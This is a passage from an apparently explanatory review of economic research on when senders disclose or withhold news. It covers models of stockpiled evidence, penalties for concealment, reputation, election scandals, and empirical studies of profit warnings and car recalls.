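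Suppose first that the receiver expects senders to disclose good evidence at once. If a sender gets it on the first day and discloses immediately, the estimate rises to 1 and then declines at a rate of λ. If the sender instead waits for a short time e, it loses (1 − p)·e, where p is the estimate under silence. But the receiver will then think the evidence is new, so from that point on the estimate will be about λ·e higher than if the sender had disclosed immediately. This advantage fades as the state becomes more likely to have changed, and the sender also discounts it, so its total value is λ·e/(λ + r), which is 0.5·e here. Waiting is therefore better if p is above 0.5. If the receiver starts at 0.95, the sender gains ten times as much from waiting as it loses.

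Now suppose the receiver expects every sender to wait. Evidence disclosed soon after the start could have arrived at any point since then, so the receiver assumes it is about half as old as it could be. That halves the gain from waiting, so waiting is now worthwhile only if p is above 0.75.

The two cut-offs in Kolb and Zhou's example are 0.5 and 0.75, and the general formulas are r/(r + λ) and (r + λ/2)/(r + λ). If the starting estimate is 0.5 or lower, senders always disclose good evidence at once. If it is above 0.75, they begin by holding it back. In between, it can't be right to expect every sender to disclose at once or every sender to hold back, so senders disclose at random from the start.

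With a starting estimate of 0.95, the equilibrium has three phases. Solving Kolb and Zhou's equations gives the dates and estimates in the table.

| Phase | What senders with good evidence do | Estimate under silence | Estimate just after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling, to about day 17 | hold it | falls from 0.95 to 0.72 | would fall from 1 to 0.84 |
| Purging, to about day 55 | disclose at random, at a rising rate | falls from 0.72 to 0.04 | falls to 0.78, then rises to 1 |
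| Transparency, from then on | disclose at once | below 0.04 | 1 |

By day 17, a silent sender has a 57 percent chance of holding good evidence, which is why the minimum principle fails. With timestamps, the silent senders who hold good evidence would already have disclosed, and silence on day 17 would be worth 0.55. Without timestamps, they stay in the silent group and raise the value of silence to 0.72.

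Senders cannot all release their evidence on the same day. If they did so on day 17, the receiver's estimate would rise to only 0.84, because most of the evidence would be old. A sender who held out slightly longer would seem to have new evidence and get an estimate close to 1, so everyone would rather wait. The release has to be gradual enough that each sender is indifferent between disclosing now and later. As the stock of old evidence runs down, a larger share of the disclosed evidence is new, so the estimate after disclosure rises. Once the stock is gone, silence is worth so little that senders no longer gain by waiting.

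In every equilibrium, if the starting estimate is above the lower cut-off, senders hold back some good evidence near the start, and the stock of withheld evidence runs out at some later date. To rule out a sudden release, Kolb and Zhou add the mild condition that once the stock has run out, the receiver does not interpret unexpected evidence as left over from before.

The three phases depend more on the equilibrium chosen. Kolb and Zhou show that only one equilibrium has this form, where the chance of disclosure on a given day is the same for old and new evidence. They also describe another, where senders disclose the oldest evidence first, so the order reveals the arrival date even though the evidence doesn't carry it. Disclosure starts immediately in that equilibrium, but evidence arrives faster than senders disclose it, so undisclosed evidence still builds up. If the starting estimate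 is above the upper cut-off, senders also take longer to reach the phase of prompt disclosure.

Kolb and Zhou consider the three-phase equilibrium more natural because a sender gains nothing by treating old evidence differently from new. This seems fair for a sender with a single piece of evidence and no outside conventions to follow, but it is less convincing for a sales team that usually books its oldest deals first.

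### Bursts of bad evidence

If the bad state can end, senders may disclose bad evidence even without timestamps, but disclosure is less favorable to them than it would be with timestamps. They can't prove that the evidence is old, so the receiver averages over all the dates on which it might have arrived. In the equilibria that Kolb and Zhou study for this case, disclosing bad evidence always lowers the receiver's estimate at first, but the sender is free of suspicion from then on.

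Kolb and Zhou prove that, for any length of time, a sender who discounts the future heavily enough will hold bad evidence for longer than that. They consider only senders impatient enough to disclose good evidence at once, and only strategies that treat old and new bad evidence alike.

Bad evidence can't come out promptly either. Suppose the receiver expected senders, from some date on, to disclose all bad evidence as soon as they got it. Any bad evidence disclosed after that date would look new, so the estimate would drop to 0. A sender who stayed silent would seem to have no evidence, and the estimate would be higher at every later moment than if the sender had disclosed. Every sender with bad evidence would therefore stay silent, contrary to what the receiver expected.

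Senders with bad evidence may all disclose it on the same few dates. In Kolb and Zhou's example, each state lasts a month on average, evidence takes three days to arrive on average, and the discount rate is 5 per month. The disclosure dates are then 12 days apart, and senders hold bad evidence until the next one.

Suppose 100 senders start together with an estimate of 0.5. In the first 12 days, 49 get good evidence and disclose it at once, 49 get bad evidence and withhold it, and 2 get no evidence. The estimate for silent senders falls to 0.20 after about a week, then recovers to 0.24 by day 12 as the hidden evidence ages. On day 12, the 49 senders with bad evidence all disclose it, and their estimate falls slightly, to 0.23. The estimate for the 2 who are still silent jumps back to 0.5, and the cycle starts again.

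A sender with bad evidence could also stay silent on day 12 and be taken for one of the 2. The estimate would then be 0.5, but it would fall to 0.20 again within about a week, and the sender would face the same choice on day 24. If the sender discloses instead, the estimate starts at 0.23, reaches 0.33 after a week and keeps rising towards 0.5. In this example, disclosure is worth only slightly more than silence.

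Senders don't disclose before day 12 because the receiver would know that the evidence was recent. On day 3, the evidence could be at most three days old, and disclosing it would lower the estimate from 0.29 to 0.05. This drop shrinks as the hidden evidence gets older.

Bad news therefore clusters without any outside event, even though evidence reaches each sender independently. Acharya and colleagues ruled out this kind of self-fulfilling delay when the value is fixed and there is no outside news. It is possible here because bad evidence becomes less damaging with age and the receiver cannot see how old each piece is.

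The prediction is weak, however, because the model does not determine the dates of the bursts, and gaps other than 12 days would work as well. The model also has an equilibrium in which bad evidence is never disclosed. The receiver would treat any bad evidence as new, and an impatient sender would rather stay silent than accept an estimate of 0. Kolb and Zhou rule this out by assuming that an unexpected disclosure tells the receiver nothing about the age of the evidence. Their proof that bursts can occur requires a very impatient sender and a starting estimate equal to the long-run average. They expect bursts from other starting points too, though not at equal intervals.

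With timestamps, senders in this example would disclose bad evidence 7.5 days after it arrived. Without them, senders in the first round of the burst equilibrium hold it for about 9 days on average, only about 1.5 days longer. More impatient senders may wait much longer without timestamps, but would still disclose after 7.5 days with them.

### Who is better off with timestamps?

The receiver's estimates are right on average, as in the one-date game, so timestamps don't change how well a sender can expect to do. A sender would therefore gain nothing by committing to a rule in advance.

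Once the evidence has arrived, though, timestamps help some senders and hurt others. In the burst equilibrium, silence is worth at least as much as it would be with timestamps. Senders who eventually get good evidence benefit from this while they wait and lose nothing later. Since the average across all senders is the same with or without timestamps, those who get bad evidence must on average do at least as well with them. The three-phase equilibrium reverses this, and senders with bad evidence do at least as well without timestamps because they are mistaken for senders who are holding back good evidence.

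Kolb and Zhou measure the receiver's loss as the squared difference between the receiver's estimate and the true state, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad. Timestamps help the receiver directly by showing how old the evidence is, and indirectly by leading senders to disclose good evidence sooner. In the three-phase example, the expected loss on day 17 is 0.20 without timestamps and 0.18 with them. For bad evidence, Kolb and Zhou show that the receiver does better with timestamps if the sender is impatient enough. This result holds, with or without bursts, in every equilibrium where senders disclose good evidence at once and treat old and new bad evidence alike.

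The assumption that evidence arrives only once matters most for bad evidence. When evidence is timestamped, a sender discloses old bad evidence partly because the receiver then has nothing left to suspect. A company that audits itself every quarter would still face suspicion after showing last quarter's bad audit, since it might be hiding a newer one. Kolb and Zhou expect old bad evidence to come out eventually if the number of pieces is limited, or if each new piece takes sufficiently longer to arrive than the last, but they have not proved it. They do prove that if the bad state is permanent, senders without timestamps still hold back good evidence when they can obtain several pieces.

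## How do penalties, reputation and deadlines move the date of disclosure?

A penalty for hiding bad news brings its disclosure forward, but it doesn't make every manager disclose immediately. If it did, silence would be so reassuring that a manager with bad news would again gain by hiding it. A manager's concern for reputation can speed up or delay disclosure, and so can a deadline. In most of the models so far, delay affected the sender only by changing the receiver's estimate. In this section's models, delay also helps or harms the sender directly.

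### The risk of getting caught

Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study a manager who has to pay if bad news comes out before the manager discloses it. One of their examples is GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Four employees had told the government about two internal studies the company had concealed.

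In the model, a company is worth 1 at the start and drops to 0 at a random date, permanently in the simplest case. The manager always knows the current value. Disclosing bad news is free, but proving that the company is still sound costs money, so the manager can't keep proving it and unraveling fails. Outside sources may discover the drop at any time, and if the manager is still hiding it then, he or she pays a penalty.

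Sound companies fail at a yearly rate λ, outsiders discover a hidden failure at a yearly rate q, and the penalty is F. Hiding a failure therefore costs the manager qF per year on average, but it keeps the company's price at that of a silent company, whereas disclosure would drop it to 0. The manager hides bad news as long as the price of a silent company is above qF.

Suppose companies fail after two years on average, outsiders need four years on average to discover a failure, and the penalty equals 2.4 years' worth of a sound company's price. Then qF is 0.6. The price of a silent company takes about 14 months to fall from 1 to 0.6, and nobody discloses bad news before then.

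If every manager with bad news disclosed it at that point, silence would prove that a company was sound. Its price would jump to 1, and each manager would rather have hidden the news. If nobody disclosed, the price would fall below 0.6 and hiding would cost more than it brought in. So managers disclose at random, at the rate that holds the price at 0.6:

λ/(1 − qF) − q = 1 per year.

A manager who is hiding a failure when the price reaches 0.6 keeps it hidden for about ten more months on average. Four times out of five the manager reveals it, and otherwise an outsider does. If the penalty is a third higher, managers start disclosing after about six months instead of 14, and a failure still hidden at that point stays hidden for another five months on average.

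The penalty also discourages managers from disclosing good news. Investors know that some managers with bad news disclose it, so they think better of those who stay silent, and a manager with a sound company has less reason to pay for proof that it is sound. This holds only if the proof is expensive enough. If it is cheap, managers disclose good news and hide bad news, as they would without a penalty.

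Managers wait longer if a failing company may recover. They then hide bad news even when the price is somewhat below qF, accepting a loss for a while in the hope that they never have to disclose anything.

In practice, damages often grow with how long the news was concealed. Suppose the penalty starts at zero and rises by 2 for every year of hiding. By Marinovic and Varas' formula, every manager then hides bad news for the same length of time, about 14 months, and discloses it when hiding becomes too expensive. Timestamped bad evidence also comes out after a fixed delay in Kolb and Zhou's model, but there the sender is waiting for the news to become less damaging.

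If the penalty for confessing rises by 0.5 for each year of delay, the manager's wait falls from 14 months to about eight, at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. A penalty that is the same on any day lengthens the wait, because the manager gains by postponing it.

A higher penalty may achieve less when the outsider is a whistle-blower who investigates for a reward. The whistle-blower investigates only if the chance of finding something is high enough, so managers must keep hiding some bad news or the investigations would stop. If the reward is fixed, doubling the penalty makes managers more forthcoming, and the whistle-blower responds by investigating half as much. More of the bad news comes from managers and less from the whistle-blower, but on average it comes out no sooner. It does come out sooner if the reward is a share of the penalty.

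### When forced disclosure makes silence safer

In the baseline model, a duty on some managers to report made the others hold their news for longer. The one-date example shows how much more they hide. If managers are informed with probability 0.75 and all of them are free to choose, the threshold is one third. Now suppose that half of the informed managers must report whatever they know. Those who know nothing still make up 25 percent of all managers, but only 37.5 percent are now both informed and free to stay silent. The threshold x has to satisfy

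x = [0.25·½ + 0.375·x·(x/2)] / [0.25 + 0.375·x],

which gives 0.39. A manager with news worth 0.36 would have disclosed it before the rule and now hides it.

| Informed managers who must report | Threshold for the others | Share of the others who disclose | Share of all informed managers whose news comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 67% | 67% |
| a quarter | 0.36 | 64% | 73% |
| half | 0.39 | 61% | 81% |
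| nine tenths | 0.47 | 53% | 95% |

The receiver's estimates improve as more news comes out. When half of the informed managers have a duty to report, the average squared error falls from 0.037 to 0.031.

The threshold would be the same if the rule caught only half of the managers with bad news, since the others would have disclosed anyway. The risk of exposure therefore makes silence more attractive unless it carries a penalty. Marinovic and Varas' model shows a similar effect even with a penalty. If F is 1 and λ is 0.5, raising q from 0.1 to 0.25 makes managers start disclosing at a higher price, and so earlier, but they then disclose at a rate of 0.42 per year instead of 0.46.

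A public signal related to the sender's news may not always help receivers. *When Public Signals Backfire* considers receivers who are partly naive about what silence means. A favourable signal raises their estimate of a silent sender, so senders disclose less. A laboratory experiment confirmed both effects. Disclosure can fall so much that receivers end up knowing less than they would have without the signal.

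### A reputation for being forthcoming

Investors who trust a manager may also take silence to mean that the manager has no news. *Reputation management and the disclosure of earnings forecasts* (Beyer and Dye, 2012) models forthcoming managers, who disclose every forecast they receive, and strategic managers, who disclose a forecast only when it suits them, considering both the share price and their reputation for being forthcoming.

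In the one-date example, forthcoming managers have the same effect as managers who must report. Silence is worth 0.39 if investors think a manager has a 50% chance of being forthcoming and 0.47 if they think the chance is 90%, so a reputation for being forthcoming is most useful to a manager who is withholding bad news.

A manager can build that reputation by disclosing bad news. The model described in Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* predicts that managers known for withholding information will work hard to change investors' minds, partly by disclosing unfavourable forecasts that may lower the share price.

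Adding a second year with fresh news to the example shows why this can be worthwhile. In the first year, a strategic manager has news worth 0.35, which investors expect strategic managers to hide. Disclosing it lowers the manager's price by 0.04 that year but convinces investors that the manager is forthcoming. Silence in the second year then brings a price of 0.50, compared with 0.36 if the manager had kept quiet in the first. On average, the second-year price rises by about 0.08, which outweighs the first-year loss if both years count equally.

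Disclosing news worth 0.35 can't stay this convincing for long, though. Once strategic managers start doing it, investors learn less about a manager from the disclosure. The motive also disappears in a manager's last year, because there is no later silence to protect.

### Keeping a failing project alive

Reputation can also make a manager hide failure indefinitely. Halac and Kremer (2020), in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, study managers who privately learn about a project and may be reluctant to end it because doing so would hurt their reputation. Their main application is a bank that keeps extending a bad loan to avoid admitting the loss. Delay in this model wastes money, whereas in most of the earlier models it only leaves investors with a worse estimate.

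The market sees whether the project is still running, but not how it is doing. Good and bad projects earn the same steady income, but a bad one also suffers occasional large losses, so the manager learns that the project is bad at the first loss. A manager who cared only about profit would then stop at once. But when the manager stops, the market learns that the project has failed and lowers its estimate to zero, whether the failure was recent or not.

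Halac and Kremer give an example in which 60 percent of projects are good. If time is measured in years, running a project known to be bad loses an average of 1.05 per year. Reputation is worth 1.2 per year multiplied by the market's estimate that the project is good. That estimate starts at 0.6 and rises as the project continues, because managers are still stopping bad projects. After about ten months it reaches 0.875, and the manager's reputation is then worth 1.05 per year, the same as the average loss from keeping a bad project going.

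Managers who see a failure before that date stop the project immediately, while those who see their first failure later never stop. Out of 100 projects, 40 are bad; managers stop 31 of these and keep the other nine running. The market's estimate stays at 0.875 from then on, because it learns nothing more about a project from seeing it continue.

Managers would always stop after a failure if reputation were worth less than 1.05 per year to them, and would never stop if it were worth more than 1.75. Permanent concealment also requires that the losses stay private, because every bad project ends eventually if each loss has some chance of becoming public.

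A larger share of good projects can increase the waste. If 70 percent are good, the market's estimate reaches 0.875 after about seven months. Only 30 of the 100 projects are now bad, but managers keep ten of them running instead of nine, and they start earlier. Halac and Kremer conclude that banks have more reason to hide bad loans in good times, when a failure looks worse by comparison.

They also find that releasing some public information about project quality at the start can do harm. A perfect signal would remove the problem, because managers could no longer influence the market's estimate. A weak signal makes some projects look better and others worse, and it adds more waste in the first group than it saves in the second. This result depends on managers learning from failures. If they learn from successes instead, as an inventor waiting for a breakthrough does, early public information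 always helps.

### Scrutiny before a deadline

*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models early release as a sign of confidence. Its main application is to an opposition party that may obtain scandalous material about a candidate before an election. The party knows whether the material will hold up, but voters must wait for journalists and investigators to find out.

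As in the other models, outsiders can't see when the sender learned the news. For example, eleven days before the 2016 American presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced that the FBI was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had learned of the new material only the day before, but critics said the FBI had had access to it for weeks.

In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues consider most reasonable, a party with a real scandal releases it at once. A party with a fake one weighs the added credibility of an early release against the extra time it gives voters to discover that the scandal is fake.

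Suppose a campaign lasts 12 months, material takes 10 months on average to arrive, and scrutiny takes 10 months on average to expose a fake. Voters initially think the candidate is equally likely to be fit or unfit for office. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 parties whose material would be real and 100 whose material would be fake.

| Months of the campaign | Real scandals released | Fake scandals released | Share of releases that are fake |
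|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 26 | 1 | 5% |
| 4–6 | 19 | 12 | 38% |
| 7–9 | 14 | 17 | 54% |
| 10–12 | 11 | 17 | 61% |
| Never | 30 | 53 | |

For almost two months, nobody releases a fake, because even if voters fully believed it, the risk of exposure before the election would be too high. After that, the advantages of early and late release balance exactly. A fake released halfway through the campaign has a 55 percent chance of surviving until the election, and if it does, voters think there is a 66 percent chance that the candidate is unfit. Averaged over both outcomes, that figure is 36 percent, the same as if the party had released nothing. Voters can't dismiss late scandals altogether, because some are real and came to light late.

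Faster scrutiny makes parties with fakes wait longer and release fewer of them. The main result, that parties with fakes wait longer, holds even when the election date is uncertain. In Acharya and colleagues' model, by contrast, managers disclose less before an announcement only if they know its date in advance.

Gratton and colleagues test the model on scandals involving American presidents seeking re-election between 1977 and 2008. The scandals become more frequent as the election approaches, and the researchers find support for their prediction that strategically delayed fakes cause the increase. In The Conversation's *Vital Signs*, Holden cites "Billygate", the October 1980 claim that President Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence.

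The increase in numbers is weak evidence by itself, since journalists and opponents probably search harder as an election approaches, and the model does not always predict an increase. In the example above, the number of releases hardly changes from quarter to quarter, while the share of fakes rises steeply. Comparing real and fake scandals is therefore a better test, but only five presidents sought re-election in those years. Gratton and colleagues also find support in data on companies going public. As the model predicts, companies with better long-run returns tend to leave investors more time between the announcement and the first day of trading.

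Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, reach a similar result for analysts who want to seem competent and choose when to predict a future event. Earlier predictions are more credible. Any prediction damages the analyst's reputation at first, and later predictions damage it more. Reputation slowly improves while the analyst stays silent.

A sender may also choose when scrutiny ends. Kolb and Zhou describe a 2025 model by Zhou in which the sender chooses when to open a disclosure window and when to close it. Opening it later gives the sender time to learn privately, and the resulting information advantage determines how long the window stays open.

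### What brings bad news forward, and what holds it back?

Managers disclose bad news sooner when hiding it would hurt them more than disclosing it, especially if the harm from waiting grows each day. They also disclose sooner when their silence draws growing suspicion or when they want to seem forthcoming in later years.

Managers withhold bad news when the company may recover or a favourable outside announcement may raise its share price. They also withhold it when admitting failure would destroy a good reputation, or when other managers' duty to report makes their own silence look innocent.

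Exposure protects the managers whom nobody has caught if it carries no penalty, but a large enough penalty makes them disclose sooner.

Deadlines, too, can make disclosure earlier or later. Marinovic and Varas consider a drug patent that is about to expire. As expiry approaches, seeming sound adds less to the company's value, so its manager gains less by hiding a side effect, but the penalty stays the same. Bad news therefore clusters shortly before expiry, and a longer patent delays it. An election has a different effect. It ends the scrutiny that matters to the sender, so weak claims come out late.

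A manager's impatience can also either hasten or delay disclosure. It discourages waiting for better news, but it weakens the motive to build a reputation by disclosing bad news.

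## Do companies delay bad news, and do their audiences see through it?

Companies seem to delay bad news on average, and their audiences see through some of the delay. The evidence is mostly indirect because researchers rarely know when a company learned something. When a company issues a profit warning in the last week of a quarter, the manager may have seen the figures two months earlier or that morning. Dain Donelson, who studied the timing of such warnings, conceded that "we can't observe when the company got the bad news" (IR Impact, *IR Papers*, 2011).

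Most studies therefore infer delay from visible signs, such as how far the share price moves on an announcement or how soon one company's warning follows another's. It is hard to rule out from these signs that the company spoke as soon as it knew the news, or as soon as it had checked it. Car recalls are a partial exception, because American law requires manufacturers to file a dated account of the events behind each recall.

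### Price reactions

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, compare how far prices move on good and bad announcements. If managers let good news out as it arrives, partly through leaks, but save up bad news until it passes some threshold, prices should fall further on bad announcements than they rise on good ones. This is because the price already reflects much of the good news by the time it is official, while the bad news comes as one large surprise. They find this difference and conclude that managers on average delay bad news.

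The announcements were dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, according to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, an unsigned university review of the paper. The review also reports that Kothari and colleagues tested four rival explanations, and that the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule of 2000 that stopped companies from giving selected analysts their news before everyone else. A ban on leaks would have shrunk the difference if leaks had been muting the public reaction to good news. Some of the original difference therefore probably came from good news getting out early rather than bad news getting out late.

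Large falls could also mean that companies volunteer bad news only when it is very bad. A company might leave small disappointments for the compulsory earnings report and warn investors about large ones on the day it discovers them. Its warnings would then cause large falls even though it had not delayed the news. A 1995 study by Kasznik and Lev provides some support for this, as it found that companies are more likely to issue a warning when the surprise is larger.

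Roychowdhury and Sletten (2012), in *Voluntary Disclosure Incentives and Earnings Informativeness*, test for delay using the compulsory report. If managers withhold bad news until they have to report it, the report should matter more, relative to other sources of information, in bad quarters than in good ones. It does, and the difference is larger when managers have not volunteered the news beforehand. Like the price test, this shows that bad news tends to come out late in the quarter, but not whether managers delayed it or learned it late.

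Another approach is to find outsiders who may have the same bad news as the manager. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) uses unusually high short selling as a stand-in for bad news that managers hold privately. Companies with more short selling disclose less bad news. The relationship is weaker where the risk of lawsuits is higher and stronger where managers have more reason to support the share price. A preference among short sellers for secretive companies could also produce the main result, but it would less easily explain why the relationship varies with managers' incentives.

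The best evidence that the delay is deliberate may come from managers who want a low share price. Stock options usually let executives buy shares later at the price on the day of the grant, so executives benefit if the price is low that day. Aboody and Kasznik (2000) found that executives delay good news until after the grant and bring bad news forward. The need to check figures can't easily explain this, since checking should take about as long before a grant as after one.

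Companies also announce in advance when they will report their earnings, so researchers can measure delays. *Time Will Tell* (Johnson and So, 2019) finds that companies that schedule their report later than expected announce worse news than those that schedule it earlier. Here too the delay may not be deliberate, because a bad quarter can give accountants more work.

### Why companies warn investors at all

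The baseline model has trouble explaining profit warnings, since its managers never volunteer news that lowers the price. Jackson and Madura (2003), in *Profit Warnings and Timing*, find that the price falls by an average of 21.7 percent over the 11 days around a warning. A manager who expects a disappointing earnings report knows that the price will fall within weeks anyway, so the manager can only choose whether it falls now or later. That choice may affect whether a lawsuit follows.

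Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, argues that companies disclose bad news early because they fear lawsuits. Shareholders are more likely to sue, and to win, if the price drops suddenly and the company seems to have known beforehand. Skinner examined the earnings disclosures of 93 randomly chosen NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. Voluntary disclosures were rare, about one for every ten quarterly earnings announcements. Good news usually came as a figure or a range for the year's earnings, while bad news was more often a statement in words about the current quarter. Among companies with large earnings surprises, 25 percent of those with bad news disclosed it early, compared with only 6 percent of those with good news.

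This result and that of Kothari and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Three quarters of the companies in Skinner's sample with very bad earnings news said nothing in advance. Earnings news is also unusual, because the company must publish it within weeks and anybody can then see what it had left out. Managers may be more forthcoming about earnings than about a failing product or a lost contract, for which no such report is due.

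It is harder to tell whether an early warning protects a company from lawsuits. In *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits* (1997), Skinner found more voluntary disclosures in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that did not. He attributed this to worse news, which gives managers more reason to warn investors and also gives shareholders more reason to sue. A 2005 study by Field and colleagues allowed for disclosure and lawsuit risk to affect each other, and found that early disclosure lowers the risk.

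Donelson found, according to IR Impact, that companies that warned investors in the last few weeks of a quarter were 45 times more likely to be sued than those that warned them in the first few weeks. That seems too large to be the effect of timing alone. The late group probably includes companies whose business collapsed near the end of the quarter, and without knowing when each company learned the bad news, nobody can separate them from companies that had known for weeks.

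Jackson and Madura find that a company's share price falls by about as much whether it warns investors well before its earnings announcement or shortly before it. This makes sense if investors only want to know what the company is worth now, unlike a court, which considers when the manager learned the news.

### Warnings that follow other warnings

Acharya and colleagues relied on an early version of a study showing that earnings warnings cluster within industries. The published version, *Within-industry timing of earnings warnings* (Tse and Tucker, 2010), uses duration analysis, which estimates how likely a company that has not yet warned is to do so at each moment, and how that likelihood changes after a competitor's warning. Tse and Tucker find that companies warn sooner when others in their industry have warned.

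An industry slump could produce the same clustering. A company might also learn from a competitor's warning that its own sales are about to fall, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Tse and Tucker test for both possibilities and conclude that the clustering is mainly due to herding. Their tests are limited by how well they measure these two influences, because researchers cannot see what a company privately knows about its own sales.

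Tse and Tucker suggest that managers warn soon after their competitors so that the shortfall looks like the industry's fault. In the disclosure models, a competitor's bad news instead lowers the price of a silent company until disclosure becomes the better choice. Both explanations predict that companies will warn after their competitors do. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by comparing companies that warn with similar ones that stay silent. In the models, the company that discloses ends up with the higher price, while a manager who is sharing the blame may be accepting a lower one.

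Share prices also fall less after a profit warning in bad times. IR Impact's *Bring on the profit warnings* (2017) describes research by Dayanandan and colleagues on almost 2,000 American warnings from 1995 to 2010. After adjusting for the market's own movement, share prices fell by 14 percent on the day of a warning during economic expansions and by 10.7 percent during contractions. The falls were largest late in an expansion. Dayanandan suggests this is because investors don't expect warnings in a boom. That gives a manager with bad news a reason to hold it until the economy weakens, although the average warning in a boom may also reveal a problem specific to the company and therefore more serious.

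If bad public news triggers disclosures, they should become more common after share prices fall for reasons outside the company. *The effect of stock price on discretionary disclosure* (Sletten, 2012), like other studies, finds that companies' disclosure decisions vary with their performance. A correlation between falling prices and disclosure would not show that one caused the other, because the same bad quarter can lower the price and give the manager something new to report. Public announcements scheduled long in advance avoid part of this problem.

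*The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts* (Kasznik and Kremer, 2014), an unpublished draft, examines 21,843 earnings forecasts that managers issued between January 1995 and December 2007. It compares their dates with the scheduled dates of the Federal Reserve's eight yearly interest-rate announcements and the monthly US employment report. Ilan Kremer also co-developed the model of public news and disclosure waves.

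Managers issued significantly more bad-news forecasts on those days than on others, but not more good-news forecasts. Since the employment report usually comes out on a Friday, Kasznik and Kremer also compare those Fridays with ordinary ones and find the same increase. Fridays in general have fewer forecasts of either kind, so a habit of releasing bad news before the weekend can't explain the increase.

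The bunching of bad news fits the idea that managers hold it until the public news is out, but the rest of the pattern fits less well. In Acharya and colleagues' model, managers waiting for an announcement also hold back good news, and some release it as soon as the announcement is over. Good-news forecasts should therefore bunch too, but they don't. The model also predicts a larger increase in disclosures after bad public news than after good, whereas the increase here is for release days in general.

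Kasznik and Kremer favour an explanation based on lawsuits. When interest rates or employment figures move the whole market, shareholders will find it harder to prove how much of a fall in the share price was due to the company's own news. Consistent with this, the bunching is stronger among companies at greater risk of being sued and for larger surprises. It is weaker when top executives are about to receive stock options, since those executives gain from a visible fall in the price.

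The managers may also hope that investors are too busy to notice, but Kasznik and Kremer find no sign that they are. Prices react as strongly to forecasts on these days as to forecasts on other days, both immediately and later. Studies of compulsory earnings announcements have given mixed results. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), for example, found a weaker immediate reaction on Fridays. Managers could be timing their bad news to exploit an inattention that does not exist, in which case price data would show only that the strategy failed.

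### Car recalls

Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2021), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, come closest to observing when the news arrived. When a car maker decides on a recall, it must send the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a chronology of the main events that led to the decision. The researchers went through 82,785 documents and extracted the chronologies of 2,120 recalls by 27 makers between 2009 and 2018. They treated the first date in each chronology as the day the maker learned of the defect and counted the days until the recall.

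BMW found a broken brake disc during a factory test drive on 2 June 2009 and decided on a recall 16 days later. But average delays across carmakers ranged from 124 days for Jaguar to 733 days for Suzuki. General Motors' 198 recalls took from 5 days to 2,581, or about seven years.

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. An earlier study covered only recalls that followed a formal investigation by the regulator, and counted from the day the investigation opened. Toyota was the fastest maker in that study, averaging 214 days. Its average is 429 days, among the longest, when the count starts on the date the maker says it became aware of the problem and recalls without an investigation are included. Marinovic and Varas recount that Toyota also had to pay a $1.2 billion penalty over its handling of unintended acceleration, which led to the recall of 8.1 million vehicles from 2009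 on.

A year's delay need not be strategic, because engineers have to reproduce a fault and find out which cars have it. If this work explained most of the delay, recalls with more reported steps should take longer. Astvansh and colleagues find no consistent relationship between the two. Fiat Chrysler reported more steps than almost any other maker and was comparatively fast. Recalls that involved a supplier also had more steps but did not necessarily take longer. This is only weak evidence against the engineering explanation, because each maker decides which events to list and a single step may stand for months of testing.

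Larger recalls took longer. This fits the baseline model, in which senders hold worse news for longer, since a larger recall is worse news. But larger recalls also had more steps, so some of the extra time may have gone to necessary work. Recalls influenced by the regulator were slower than voluntary ones. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that the regulator steps in when a maker delays, but difficult defects could both take longer and attract the regulator's attention.

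The makers report the starting dates themselves. To check them, the researchers searched more than 1.6 million consumer complaints to the regulator for any that described the recalled defect before the maker claimed to know of it. They found such complaints for 21 recalls, or 1 percent. Counting from those complaints instead lengthens the average delay by only 4.5 days.

This check is reassuring about defects that drivers had noticed, but it can't detect a maker that knew from its own tests. The data also leave out 97 recalls whose chronologies were missing or had no dates, and those makers may have been the least forthcoming. More importantly, the data include only defects that ended in a recall. A fault that a maker has known about for ten years and still not disclosed does not appear, so the averages probably understate how long makers wait to disclose defects.

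*Hiding in the Herd*, led by Ujjal Mukherjee and co-written by George Ball from the first project, studies whether recalls come in clusters. It covers 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and fits a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as with earthquakes and aftershocks. The model assigns 73 percent of the recalls to clusters, each with a leading recall and an average of 7.6 followers within 34 days.

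These averages imply that clusters filled about half of the 48 years, with a recall about every four days inside them and about every ten days outside them. That difference is large, but some busy stretches would appear even if recalls came at random, and counting those as clusters exaggerates it. Shared suppliers could also cause clusters, because one faulty part can give several makers the same bad news at once. Astvansh and colleagues classify 47 percent of their recalls as involving a supplier.

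The effect on share prices gives makers a reason to wait. The stock market penalty for a leading recall was up to 67 percent larger than for a follower. The advantage of following faded as time passed after the leading recall, and the penalty for leading grew with the time since the last cluster ended. A maker that expects someone else to go first can therefore reduce its penalty by holding its own recall for a few days or weeks. However, part of the leader's larger penalty may be due to the severity of the defect, because makers with the most dangerous defects may be unable to wait, and investors would punish such defects more heavily whatever the date.

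Awareness dates could help settle the question by showing whether followers already knew of their defects when the leader announced its recall. The chronologies contain such dates, but Kaitlin Wowak, another of the researchers, says in the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that the regulator does not specifically ask for them. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical device recalls, does require them.

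### Estimating what silent managers know

Some researchers fit a disclosure model to companies' forecasts to estimate how much news managers conceal. They set the model's unknowns, such as how often managers are informed, so that its forecasts resemble the real ones. The method doesn't require knowing when managers learned a particular piece of news, but its estimates are reliable only if the model is accurate.

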